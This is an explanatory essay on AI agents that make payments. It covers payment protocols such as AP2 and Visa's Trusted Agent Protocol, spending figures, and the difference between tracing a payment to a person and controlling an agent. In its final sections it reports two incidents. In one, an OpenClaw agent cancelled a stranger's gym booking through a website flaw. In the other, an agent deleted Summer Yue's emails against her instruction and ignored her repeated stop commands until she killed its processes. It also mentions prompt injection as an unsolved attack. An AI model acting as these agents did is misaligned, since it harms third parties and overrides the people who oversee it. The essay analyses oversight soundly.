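# Tracing an AI agent's money to a person versus controlling the agent

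## How an AI agent comes to spend money, and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment. For example, a person might ask it to buy a flight to Lisbon in early May for under $400. The agent makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it buys a ticket or stops without buying one. A chatbot given the same request lists flights and leaves the person to buy the ticket.

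Automatic payments, such as standing orders for rent and card subscriptions, existed before AI agents. A person sets the payee, amount and date of these payments in advance. With an AI agent, the person sets a goal and perhaps a maximum price, and the software chooses the seller, product, amount and time. The same instruction can lead to a different purchase a week later because prices have changed or because the model's output varies between runs.

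The payments industry calls spending by AI agents "agentic commerce", a term that covers two kinds of spending. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026), which introduces research that Visa funded and carried out with the analytics firm Artemis, separates them by size. In the first kind, agents book flights or manage subscriptions for people, at ordinary prices and mostly by card. In the second, software pays other software, usually well under a dollar, for a database query or a few seconds of computing. A fixed card fee can cost more than a payment that small, so these payments have moved to digital currency.

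### The parties to a payment

Suppose a woman asks an agent to buy a television. She is the principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. In the law of agency, the principal also has the right to control the agent. The operator is whoever sets up and runs the agent. The provider makes or hosts the AI model or the agent product.

One party often fills several of these roles. If the woman uses Muse, the personal agent Meta introduced in September 2026, Meta is both provider and operator, and she only gives instructions. If she installs agent software on her own computer and connects it to a model from OpenAI, she is both principal and operator, and OpenAI is a provider. A company that uses an agent to reorder stock is usually principal and operator too, but it acts through an employee, who may have left by the time something goes wrong.

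The other parties are the same as in any card purchase. The merchant sells the television. A payment processor and the merchant's bank, the acquirer, handle the merchant's side. The issuer is the bank that gave the woman her card, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages and money between the two banks.

### How an agent gets money to spend

In the most familiar arrangement, the user saves a card with the agent's provider or in a digital wallet, and the agent pays with it. An agent that has the real card number could leak it, so payment firms replace the number with something less valuable. One replacement is a token, a stand-in number that works only in a permitted setting. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026), when an agent pays through Mastercard's Agent Pay, the network verifies that the buyer authorised the agent,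 and both the merchant and the issuer know that an agent is buying. Another replacement is a virtual card number that works once. Link, the digital wallet of the payment processor Stripe, creates such a number when the shopping agent Instinct makes a purchase, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Mastercard does not support one-time numbers as a solution and sees them as a step towards full tokens.

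A user can also give the agent access to an account. With a wallet such as Link, the user connects the agent and sets a budget. Some users have simply given agents their bank passwords. According to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), a bank's systems cannot tell an agent that logs in with a customer's password from the customer, and they give it the same permissions. Mills (2026) reported in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* that this was already happening, and in October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab each said that they do not allow it. Schwab's chief executive said that the firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. These firms keep open, or are building, connections that let an agent read a balance but not pay anyone.

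The third arrangement needs no bank. A bank will not open an account for a piece of software, but any program can generate the cryptographic keys to a digital-currency wallet, and whoever has the keys can spend what is in it. The money is usually a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer keeps at the value of one dollar. Some users hold the keys themselves and have the agent propose payments for them to approve, a step that CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to automatic spending. Others leave the keys with the agent. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, a venture investor with a stake in the field, describes a developer whose agent needs a web-scraping service at one cent a query. The appeal for the developer is that the agent can try the service once with "no account, just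 a wallet".

Companies have built competing technical standards for this. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that the opening speaker at a June 2026 legal roundtable counted four major ones from the past year, each working at a different layer of the payment system.

### One purchase from instruction to settlement

The television example shows which steps people take themselves. We assume the woman has connected her agent to a digital wallet that holds her card.

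| Stage | What happens | Does a person act? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She describes the television and names a budget. | Yes |
| Search and choice | The agent reads shops' pages, compares models and picks one. | No |
| Confirmation | Some products show her the basket and wait for approval; others go straight on. | Only if the product asks |
| Checkout | The wallet supplies a card number, and the agent enters it with her address in the shop's form. | No |
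| Authorisation | The shop's processor sends a request through the card network. The issuer's software checks the funds and the signs of fraud, and approves or declines within seconds. | No |
| Settlement | Over the next days the issuer pays the merchant's bank and adds the sum to her bill. | No |
| Review | She opens the box or reads her statement, and may return the set or dispute the charge. | Yes, if she looks |

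The user is certain to act only at the start. In the second stage the agent chooses for her, and agents do not yet choose reliably. Visa tested 22 agents, each making 15 purchases of a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the purchases matched what the user needed, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). She can limit the damage beforehand by capping the agent's spending, which Walmart lets customers do at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026).

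The merchant may not know that an agent is placing the order. Some agents, such as ChatGPT, buy through a protocol, a set of agreed messages by which the shop hands its checkout to the agent. Others, such as Muse, use the shop's ordinary web pages as a human customer would. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a live count by a fraud-prevention company, found that 80% of the agent orders on its network in the week of 23 November 2026 were placed on shops' ordinary pages, up from 15% in early September. Muse's arrival in between probably accounts for much of the increase.

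Once someone has put money in a digital currency wallet, a program can make purchases with no person involved. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the blockchain indexing company Bitquery, describes how this works under x402, a payment standard that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase helped to create. A program requests something from a server, and the server returns a price, often a fraction of a cent. The program signs a payment with its key. The server checks the signature and delivers what was requested, and an intermediary called the facilitator posts the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The exchange takes about a second. Bitquery found one wallet that had paid the same address every third of a second for 52 days, making 13.2 million payments with nobody approving any of them. A public ledger does not record whether an AI model controls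 a wallet, so Bitquery infers this from the payment pattern, which an ordinary script could also produce.

### How much agents spend

The best measured figure for agent shopping is small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same days of 2025, so the agents' share was about one dollar in 2,000. That ratio is rough because it compares agent orders in 2026 with total payments in 2025, and because Link carries only some of Stripe's agent payments. The consultancy Bain & Company, cited by iProUP, put agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Mastercard was already citing those percentages in July, before Muse existed. In October,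 Visa's chief executive still called the business "very small" on an earnings call, according to *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026). About 500 of the roughly 320 million trips and orders on Uber in the last week of October came through agents, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026).

Agent orders are growing very fast from this base. Forter counted 197 times as many in Cyber Week 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Forter doesn't give the number of agent orders, though, so the total may still be small.

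Headline totals for agent payments in digital currency consist mostly of other transactions. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in August 2026 in payments of the type that x402 uses, but 88% of it went through a single contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. Sorting the remainder by price and destination, and excluding two loops in which the same wallets repeatedly paid the same addresses, left about 2.2 million agent payments a month. The data firm Allium, whose figures COINTURK reproduces, found 68.3 million agent payments in the third quarter, worth only $3.7 million, or about five cents each. Visa reports 109.6 million x402 payments worth $15.0 million from May 2025 to April 2026, after removing trades that people make with themselves to inflate volume. CryptoSlate, using data from the same analytics firm, reports a monthly peak of 4.85 million, and even twelve months at that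 peak would total less than 60 million. The number of payments therefore depends heavily on the filter. Once analysts remove transfers between blockchains and self-trading, the payments total a few million dollars a quarter.

Many of the larger published figures on AI shopping count human shoppers or bots rather than purchases by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports a 91% rise in "AI traffic" to American shops, which counts people who clicked a link in an AI tool and then shopped for themselves. The software company Salesforce estimated that AI "influenced" 23% of holiday orders and that bots and crawlers made up 30% of traffic to online shops on Thanksgiving, according to Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей*. Salesforce also found that only about 8% of shoppers had ever used an agent to make a purchase, according to KTVU's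 *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*.

The research firm eMarketer expects AI agents to complete $1.44 billion of American online retail sales in 2026, according to Digiday. That is under a tenth of what Americans spent online on Cyber Monday. The firm expects growth of about 11% a year to 2028. Hobart-Williams notes that some analysts predict a world market of up to $5 trillion by 2030, while others predict a tiny fraction of that.

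### Why regulators and payment firms want a person behind each agent

An AI agent can spend money, but under American law it cannot be held liable for doing so. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), citing an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, reports that software has no legal personhood. It therefore cannot own property or take on obligations, and a court cannot order it to pay damages. Like an agent, a company cannot be imprisoned, but it has directors and owns property that a court can take. With an agent, a claimant or regulator has to find a user, developer, platform or other party whom the law recognises.

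Payment firms have their own practical reasons to link an agent's payments to a person. Laws against money laundering require banks to know who their customers are. Merchants want to know whom they are selling to, as a Visa executive said in November 2026 when the company extended its testing programme for agent payments to merchants and their banks (Visa, 2026). When a buyer disputes a charge, someone has to establish what the buyer ordered, and Visa points out that the dispute rules depend on a single clear order placed at human speed. There is no settled way to reverse a payment that passed through a chain of agents. It is also unsettled who should bear the loss, and Visa lists the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model and the merchant as possibilities. Signed records of what a user authorised, and schemes that give each agent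 a verifiable identity, are attempts to establish the link to a person in advance.

### Two separate questions

Linking an agent to a person helps to settle who answers for it, but someone else may be able to stop it. In November 2026, for example, the American bank Wells Fargo introduced new terms for online access. National Law Review reports that under these terms the customer counts as having authorised every transaction an agent starts. The bank disclaims any duty to monitor the agent but reserves the right to cut off its access at any time. The customer can presumably withdraw the agent's access too, if she knows something is wrong.

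The wallet that Bitquery found making a payment every third of a second raises the same problem without a bank. Somebody put money into it, and an investigator might eventually identify that person, who would then answer for the payments. But the owner could have stopped them in time only if someone was watching. An owner who checked the wallet once a day would find about 250,000 new payments.

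## What a trace to a person proves

Traceability means being able to follow a payment or action back to an identified person or company. When an AI agent pays, the trace has four links, running from the payment to the credential used to pay (such as a card token or wallet key), then to the agent that used the credential, then to an authorization, and then to a person whose identity someone has verified. Several companies each hold part of the evidence.

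| Link | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to credential | A record that a particular token, account or key paid | The issuer and card network, or a public blockchain |
| Credential to agent | The agent's signature on its request, made with a key registered to that agent | The merchant and the card network |
| Agent to authorization | A signed statement of what the agent may buy | The merchant, the wallet and the agent's provider |
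| Authorization to person | The user's signature, or the provider's assurance that she agreed, together with a bank's identity check | The bank and the agent's provider |

If an agent types a saved card's number into a shop's form, the issuer can name the cardholder, but neither the shop nor the issuer can tell whether the cardholder, her agent or a thief typed it. When a payment comes from a digital-currency wallet whose key a program generated, the blockchain shows which key paid, but no bank has checked who is behind it.

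Most of the new evidence consists of digital signatures. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the signed document since. The check cannot show who used the private key or what that person understood.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol records a purchase

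Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. Its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the wallet, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. With separate mandates, companies that only need to move the money don't see what is in the basket.

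If the user is present at the time of purchase, the process runs as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved.
3. The user reads the mandates there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them.
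4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and releases a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the merchant's signed basket. Any change to it would produce a different hash, so an investigator can later match the two mandates and confirm what was in the basket.

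If the user will be absent, the agent drafts "open" mandates containing her limits and its own public key, and she approves them in advance on the trusted surface. When the agent finds a basket it judges suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its private key and presents them with the open ones. The wallet checks the payment against her payment limits, and the merchant checks the basket against her shopping limits. Both checks must run in ordinary code. A merchant that cannot tell whether the basket meets a limit can return an error, which brings the user back to approve the purchase herself. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the one in its sample lasts an hour.

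These checks exist because the designers do not trust the agent. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. The limits are supposed to contain the damage if that happens.

The signature on a mandate may not be the user's own. In one version of the scheme, the user signs mandates with a digital credential from an outside issuer. The merchant may still learn very little about her. In AP2's sample, it receives the last four digits of a card, the card network and a credential number, and would have to go through the issuer to get her name. In the other version, the user agrees on the provider's screen, and the agent's provider then signs with its own key. This signature proves only that the provider vouches for her consent. The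 sample open mandates in AP2's documentation carry a provider's key.

### Checks on the agent itself

AP2 leaves merchants to decide which agents they will deal with. Checks for this purpose establish what an agent is and who runs it before it transacts. The payments industry calls them "know your agent" checks, after the "know your customer" checks that banks make on people.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol performs such a check on a shop's website. Websites used to identify automated visitors by their network address and the name the software gave, but software can fake both, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Under Visa's protocol, an approved agent signs each request to the shop. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* states that the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. The merchant, or a company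 that runs its web infrastructure, also looks the agent up in Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The signature covers the time of the request, so a thief cannot record a valid request and send it again later.

The agent sends up to three kinds of information with its signature. One is a signal that Visa calls "Agent Intent", which indicates that the agent is trusted and wants to look at or buy a specific product. Another shows whether the consumer already has an account with the merchant. The third, payment data, is optional. The initial specifications apply only to Visa's network, according to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. Together, the signature and this information are good evidence that a known agent made the request. But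 "Agent Intent" describes what the agent intends, so it is weaker evidence of what the user wanted than a mandate she signed.

Some firms want a fuller registration. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper by executives at the identity company ChainIT about their own product, describes one. The registration record lists the agent's organization, a responsible party, the tools the agent may use, its risk class and its public key. According to the paper, this record establishes "what the workload is, not what it may do". Permission to spend goes in another record, which identifies who granted the authority, for what purpose, up to what amount and for how long.

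### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a signed statement that a particular agent may act for a particular person until a fixed date. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for open networks that have no central authority to register agents. The credential identifies the agent by a decentralized identifier, which the agent's owner creates from a public key without asking a registrar. A merchant or another agent can check the signature and dates, and can look up revocations in a shared registry, usually a blockchain.

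If a scheme registers only a key, an operator could register one AI model and then run a different one under the same key. Ramil and colleagues therefore add a fingerprint of the model and a record of how it normally behaves, so that a swapped model would show up as a change in behaviour. To identify the person, they rely on whatever identity she already has online, such as an account login or her own decentralized identifier. These can lead to a legal name only if a bank, government or other issuer has checked her documents at some point.

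Standards for this are still at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has several drafts in circulation. One of them, *AI-Auth* (2026), applies existing login and permission standards to agents and is meant to identify the gaps that remain.

### Running shoes under $120

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy "running shoes under $120" while she is at work. She wears a size 9. The agent buys a size 10 for $112 in a clearance sale that does not allow returns. The agent, the wallet and the merchant all follow AP2 correctly.

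The agent first has to turn her sentence into limits that software can check. AP2 has limits for the price range, approved merchants, means of payment, date, number of repeat payments and total budget. The only built-in limits on the goods themselves are a quantity and a list of acceptable products, each with an identification number. There is no field for "running shoes" or "size 9", so her size is part of the mandate only if the agent lists pairs in that size.

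She might not notice a mistake in the list. In AP2's sample mandate for a pair of sneakers, the size appears in the product's identifier, while the title is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". A sample confirmation screen in the documentation has columns for name, quantity, price and total, but not size. Suppose the agent finds a dozen pairs at two shops, and one is the wrong size, a 10, because the shop's page had that size selected. She looks over the twelve names, sees nothing wrong and approves the list with her fingerprint. When the agent buys the size 10, the merchant's software confirms that the product is on her list and the quantity is correct, and the wallet confirms that $112 is below the $120 limit. Both then approve the purchase, as AP2 requires.

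The agent could also have left out the list of products, since AP2 does not require any particular limit. Any item at the right price from an approved shop would then pass the checks. A merchant unsure what she wanted could ask her to come back and confirm, but would not have to.

AP2 has no built-in limit for returns either. In version 0.1, an "intent mandate" could record whether the purchase had to be refundable and, in plain language, how the agent understood the user's request. In version 0.2 the agent must still repeat the request back to the user before she approves it, but the standard mandates have no field for recording what the agent told her. Developers can define new limits, such as "refundable only". But merchants must treat any limit their software doesn't recognise as unmet, so a new limit blocks purchases until merchants adopt it.

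The resulting record answers some questions about the purchase and leaves others open.

| Question | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Which key approved the limits? | The signature identifies the user's credential or the provider's key. |
| What were the limits? | The open mandates contain them in full. |
| What did the agent buy, and from whom? | The merchant's signed basket has the item and price, and can include the size and the return policy. |
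| Did the purchase fit the limits? | Anyone with the complete record can run the checks again. |
| Who approved? | Someone passed the check on the trusted surface, probably the user. |
| Did she notice the wrong size? | No evidence. |
| Was she watching when the agent bought? | No evidence, except that she did not approve the final basket. |
| Did she want this pair? | No evidence beyond the limits. |

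AP2 describes the mandates and receipts as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", which is fair if "saw" means what was on the screen. If the agent had chosen a $150 pair, bought two pairs or used a shop outside her list, the mandates would have prevented the purchase or given her strong evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. But the mandates count against her over the size 10 shoes, because the merchant can show that she approved the shoes. Liability law and network rules determine whether she or the merchant should bear the loss.

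### Testing the links

The link between a credential and its owner fails if someone else has the credential. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft standard, warns that any secret people have to copy to where the software runs will eventually end up somewhere it should not. AP2 reduces this risk by putting the agent's public key in each open mandate, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. This does not stop someone who takes over the user's phone and can pass its fingerprint or passcode check. It also does not help when the owner lends out the account. If a man lets his brother run an agent on his account, every signature is valid, but the trace identifies the account holder instead of the brother who ran the agent.

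One person can run many agents at once, since copying an agent costs almost nothing. Ramil and colleagues include in their list of threats a single party that runs a swarm of agents, each with a valid identity. Tracing one of those agents to its owner does not reveal the others. Limits also apply to each authorization separately. Under AP2, a budget covers the payments made with one open mandate, so a user with ten mandates of $100 each has authorized $1,000, and neither the merchants nor the wallets need to see the total. An agent can also present a single mandate to two shops at the same moment. AP2's designers tell agent developers to prevent this in code. Wallets and payment processors may reject the duplicate, but they do not have to.

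Agents can also pass work to other agents. A shopping agent might ask a second agent to compare prices, and that agent might ask a third to check delivery dates. AP2 could in principle carry a mandate from one agent to the next, but the current specification leaves this out. Researchers have built ways to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes credentials that each agent can narrow but not widen before handing them on, so the third agent can never have more authority than the first. This protects the limits and leaves a trail back to the person at the start.

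The trail may still lead to an instruction that no longer applies. Zhou and Zhang point out that a delegated agent can go on working after the agent that hired it has changed its plan. Under one method they describe for withdrawing permission, an agent that several others share keeps its access as long as at least one of them still has valid authority to use it. They also warn that permission for one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it. An investigator who finds a valid credential at the start of the chain therefore has to check each handover.

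The trace often ends at a company. Identifying the company is usually easy, since it has a registration number and officers on record, but it is harder to establish whether anyone there had authority over the payment. Blackburn and colleagues describe failures that already happen without AI. A finance director may be using a delegation that the company has since changed, or two managers may approve payments on a screen that doesn't match the file the bank receives. An agent can likewise produce a valid signature after the employee who set it up has lost the authority to do so. Their solution is to check the company's current record of who may authorize what immediately before each payment, then issue a single-use permission for that exact payment. ChainIT sells this service and the paper describes its design, so the paper is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the solution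 works. ChainIT's registration record also allows a company to list "a responsible party or role". A job title can stay on file after the person who understood the agent has left, and their successor may not know that the agent exists.

### The criticism that a record is no help with an unwanted purchase

The most direct published criticism is Luitel (2026), *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, which describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, attributes the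 problem to standing permissions. The user may have connected the agent to her shopping account weeks earlier, and that connection still allows a purchase even though her latest instruction forbids one.

He proposes that the provider turn each request into limits for that task, show them to the user for approval, and sign a record that links her account, the agent and the task. A reference number for the task would then go with every request, and the retailer would check the limits before taking the order. The provider would also keep the user's original words so that an investigator could compare them with the limits.

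Luitel thinks AP2 meets some of his requirements, but he objects that it does not decide who bears the loss, or specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it. AP2's specification confirms both evidence gaps, since it places dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope. *Fortune* republished the article under a stronger headline, which claims that Google's tracking is no help when an agent buys something the user did not approve.

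AP2's FAQ addresses the same concern in general terms. On incorrect purchases, it says a transaction must rest on proof of the user's intent, such as a signed checkout mandate, and not on an AI model's interpretation alone. On accountability, it says a card network can compare the mandate with the details of a dispute. According to the FAQ, AP2 supplies supporting evidence and leaves the decisions to the networks.

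This is a good answer to the case of the shirt. A user who told her agent not to buy anything would not have signed a checkout mandate, and a merchant following AP2 has to refuse an order without one. This answer works only if the merchant uses the protocol, and most agent orders in Forter's count went through shops' ordinary web pages. It fails in the case of the running shoes even if everyone uses AP2, because the purchase was within the limits the user signed. Luitel's comparison of the original words with the limits would not settle that case either. The user asked for "running shoes under $120" and mentioned neither her size nor returns, so the comparison would show that the agent had followed her instruction.

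The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents with authority to act for a user to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the records of the different companies involved. NIST's February 2026 draft paper on agent identity proposes to start with agents that work inside a single organization and leave for later those that arrive from untrusted outside sources, such as a shopping agent that visits a retailer's website.

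## What it takes to direct and stop an agent

A trace helps an investigator find out, after a purchase, who is accountable for it. Control concerns what someone can do before and during the purchase. A person controls an agent if she can in practice set its goal, notice when it departs from what she wants, and stop it in time.

A person can have some of these abilities without the others. In the running shoes example, the user set the goal and could have refused the list on her phone, but she didn't notice the size 10. If a wallet app alerts its owner to every payment, she may notice a strange one within seconds, but by then a stablecoin payment will already have gone through. The time available to stop an action also varies. A shop may cancel an order until it ships the goods, while a payment under x402 takes about a second.

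### The right to control and the ability to do it

The principal's legal right to control the agent may help her in a dispute, because she can argue that the agent exceeded its authority, but it does not make the agent stop. An employer who phones a human buyer to cancel an order can expect him to understand, and the buyer could lose his job if he refuses. An instruction to an AI agent works only if the model or some other part of the software acts on it.

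*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, separates the power to end an agent's authority from the power to end its operation. The principal holds the first power because she grants the agent's mandate, which the paper defines as any authorization to act on her behalf that she can withdraw. The owner holds the second because it keeps the agent running and can shut it down. Different parties can hold the two powers, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. On these definitions, a woman who shops with Muse is the principal and Meta is the owner. The card payment leads to her, although Meta is the party that can shut the agent down.

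Dias Ferreira argues that every agent needs "an identifiable owner with an effective shutdown power". Card tokens, signed mandates and agent registries go some way towards identifying the owner, but they do little to help the owner shut the agent down, apart from making an authorization expire.

### The tracking and tracing conditions

In the debate about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, philosophers have worked out what control over an autonomous system requires. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant until *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one.

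They first reject the idea that having a human "in the loop" is enough. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but may lack both the information and the options to influence what happens. The shopper who approves twelve pairs of shoes on a screen that doesn't show their sizes is in a similar position.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own account starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, recognize the reason to go out, and still be unable to, so their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through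 which people act, and so arrive at two conditions for control.

Under the **tracking condition**, the system has to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. One example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

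The agent that bought the size 10 shoes fails the same test. It used the size selected on the shop's page, so it would have bought the same pair for a user who wore a size 7. For a user who wore a size 10, both the purchase and its record would have looked correct, so a record of one purchase cannot establish tracking. Someone would have to run the agent again with different users and shops and see whether its choices change as they should. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that tracking be reliable enough for the purpose.

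Under the **tracing condition**, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for it. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver cannot control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink.

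The same person has to meet both parts of the condition. If the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition, even though everyone may be acting in good faith. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a civilian version in an article on cars that drive themselves part of the time. The manufacturer knows where the system fails and shifts responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions, while the driver agrees to the terms but trusts the car too much. A provider that knows how often its shopping agent buys the wrong thing, and whose terms make the customer responsible for every purchase, would create the same gap.

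The tracing condition requires that someone understand the agent, unlike payment traceability, which depends on records. An engineer who appears in no payment record may meet the condition, and the person at the end of the payment trail may understand nothing about the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the condition is meant to ensure that some people are able and willing to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame.

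Their account is also looser than the question about payments, because it requires only that some human's reasons guide the system, not necessarily the user's. A system can be under meaningful human control while it follows the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. Control also doesn't make the outcome good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war is in control of an unlawful attack, and a fraudster is in control of an agent that does exactly what he wants. To learn whether the person at the end of a payment trace controls the agent, we have to ask whether the agent responds to that person's reasons.

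### Near and distant reasons

A user who lets an agent choose the shop gives up some decisions, but not necessarily control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain why by ranking reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. Near reasons are simple and immediate, such as the intention to brake now. Distant reasons are broader and usually come earlier, such as the plan to go home. Social norms and laws are more distant still. A train passenger decides where to be and when, and leaves the speed and route to others. The trip satisfies her distant reason even though she expresses no near ones.

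Problems arise when a system follows the near reasons but not the distant ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. It borrows Mecacci's example of a car that slows, merges and yields correctly but doesn't follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. AP2's standard limits mostly express near reasons. They leave out the more distant reason that the user wants shoes she can run in.

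The distant reason may also concern other people. Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes a message from an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source tool that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. The user was fourth on the waiting list for a gym booking. The agent found that the gym's website did not check who was cancelling a reservation, cancelled the reservation of the person first on the list as a test, and reported that the user had moved up to third. This served the user's wish for a place, but it is hard to believe that the user would have wanted it done that way, and the person who lost their place had no say.

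Distant reasons also make it hard to notice when an agent departs from them. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. If she reviews each message before it goes out, she has little reason to use an agent, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a harm only after many small actions have added up to it. They propose setting more of the rules before the agent starts.

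### Who holds which part of control

Several parties usually share control over one agent. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for this in their theory, in which even a company or a state can be a controller. For an agent that spends money, control is divided roughly as follows.

The user sets the goal and the budget, and decides which accounts to connect and how often to check on the agent. The tool maker writes the software around the model, and so decides what the agent remembers, when it asks for approval and which messages stop it. The model provider influences how reliably the agent follows instructions and, if it hosts the model, can also cut the agent off by refusing its requests. The platforms on which the agent acts, such as shops, banks and wallets, can each refuse to serve it.

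A payment trace identifies the user, who may have the smallest share of control over the agent. A Muse customer can write an instruction and, presumably, press whatever stop button Meta gives her, but she cannot inspect the software or switch off the computer it runs on. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can do both, although the tool maker still determines what happens to a message she sends. This difference in control mattered a good deal in a case from February 2026.

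### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She ran the AI agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home, and after trying it on a small test inbox, she used it on her real one. Willison (2026) reproduces her instruction, which was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started deleting emails. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the software condenses the earlier part into a summary. The summary kept the task of clearing the inbox but left out her instruction to wait.

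Yue was watching on her phone. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what is going on, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it did not stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

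Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it "attempted" to delete them. Yue's post describes the deletion as in progress. The commands in her screenshot moved messages to the trash, and email services can usually restore messages from there.

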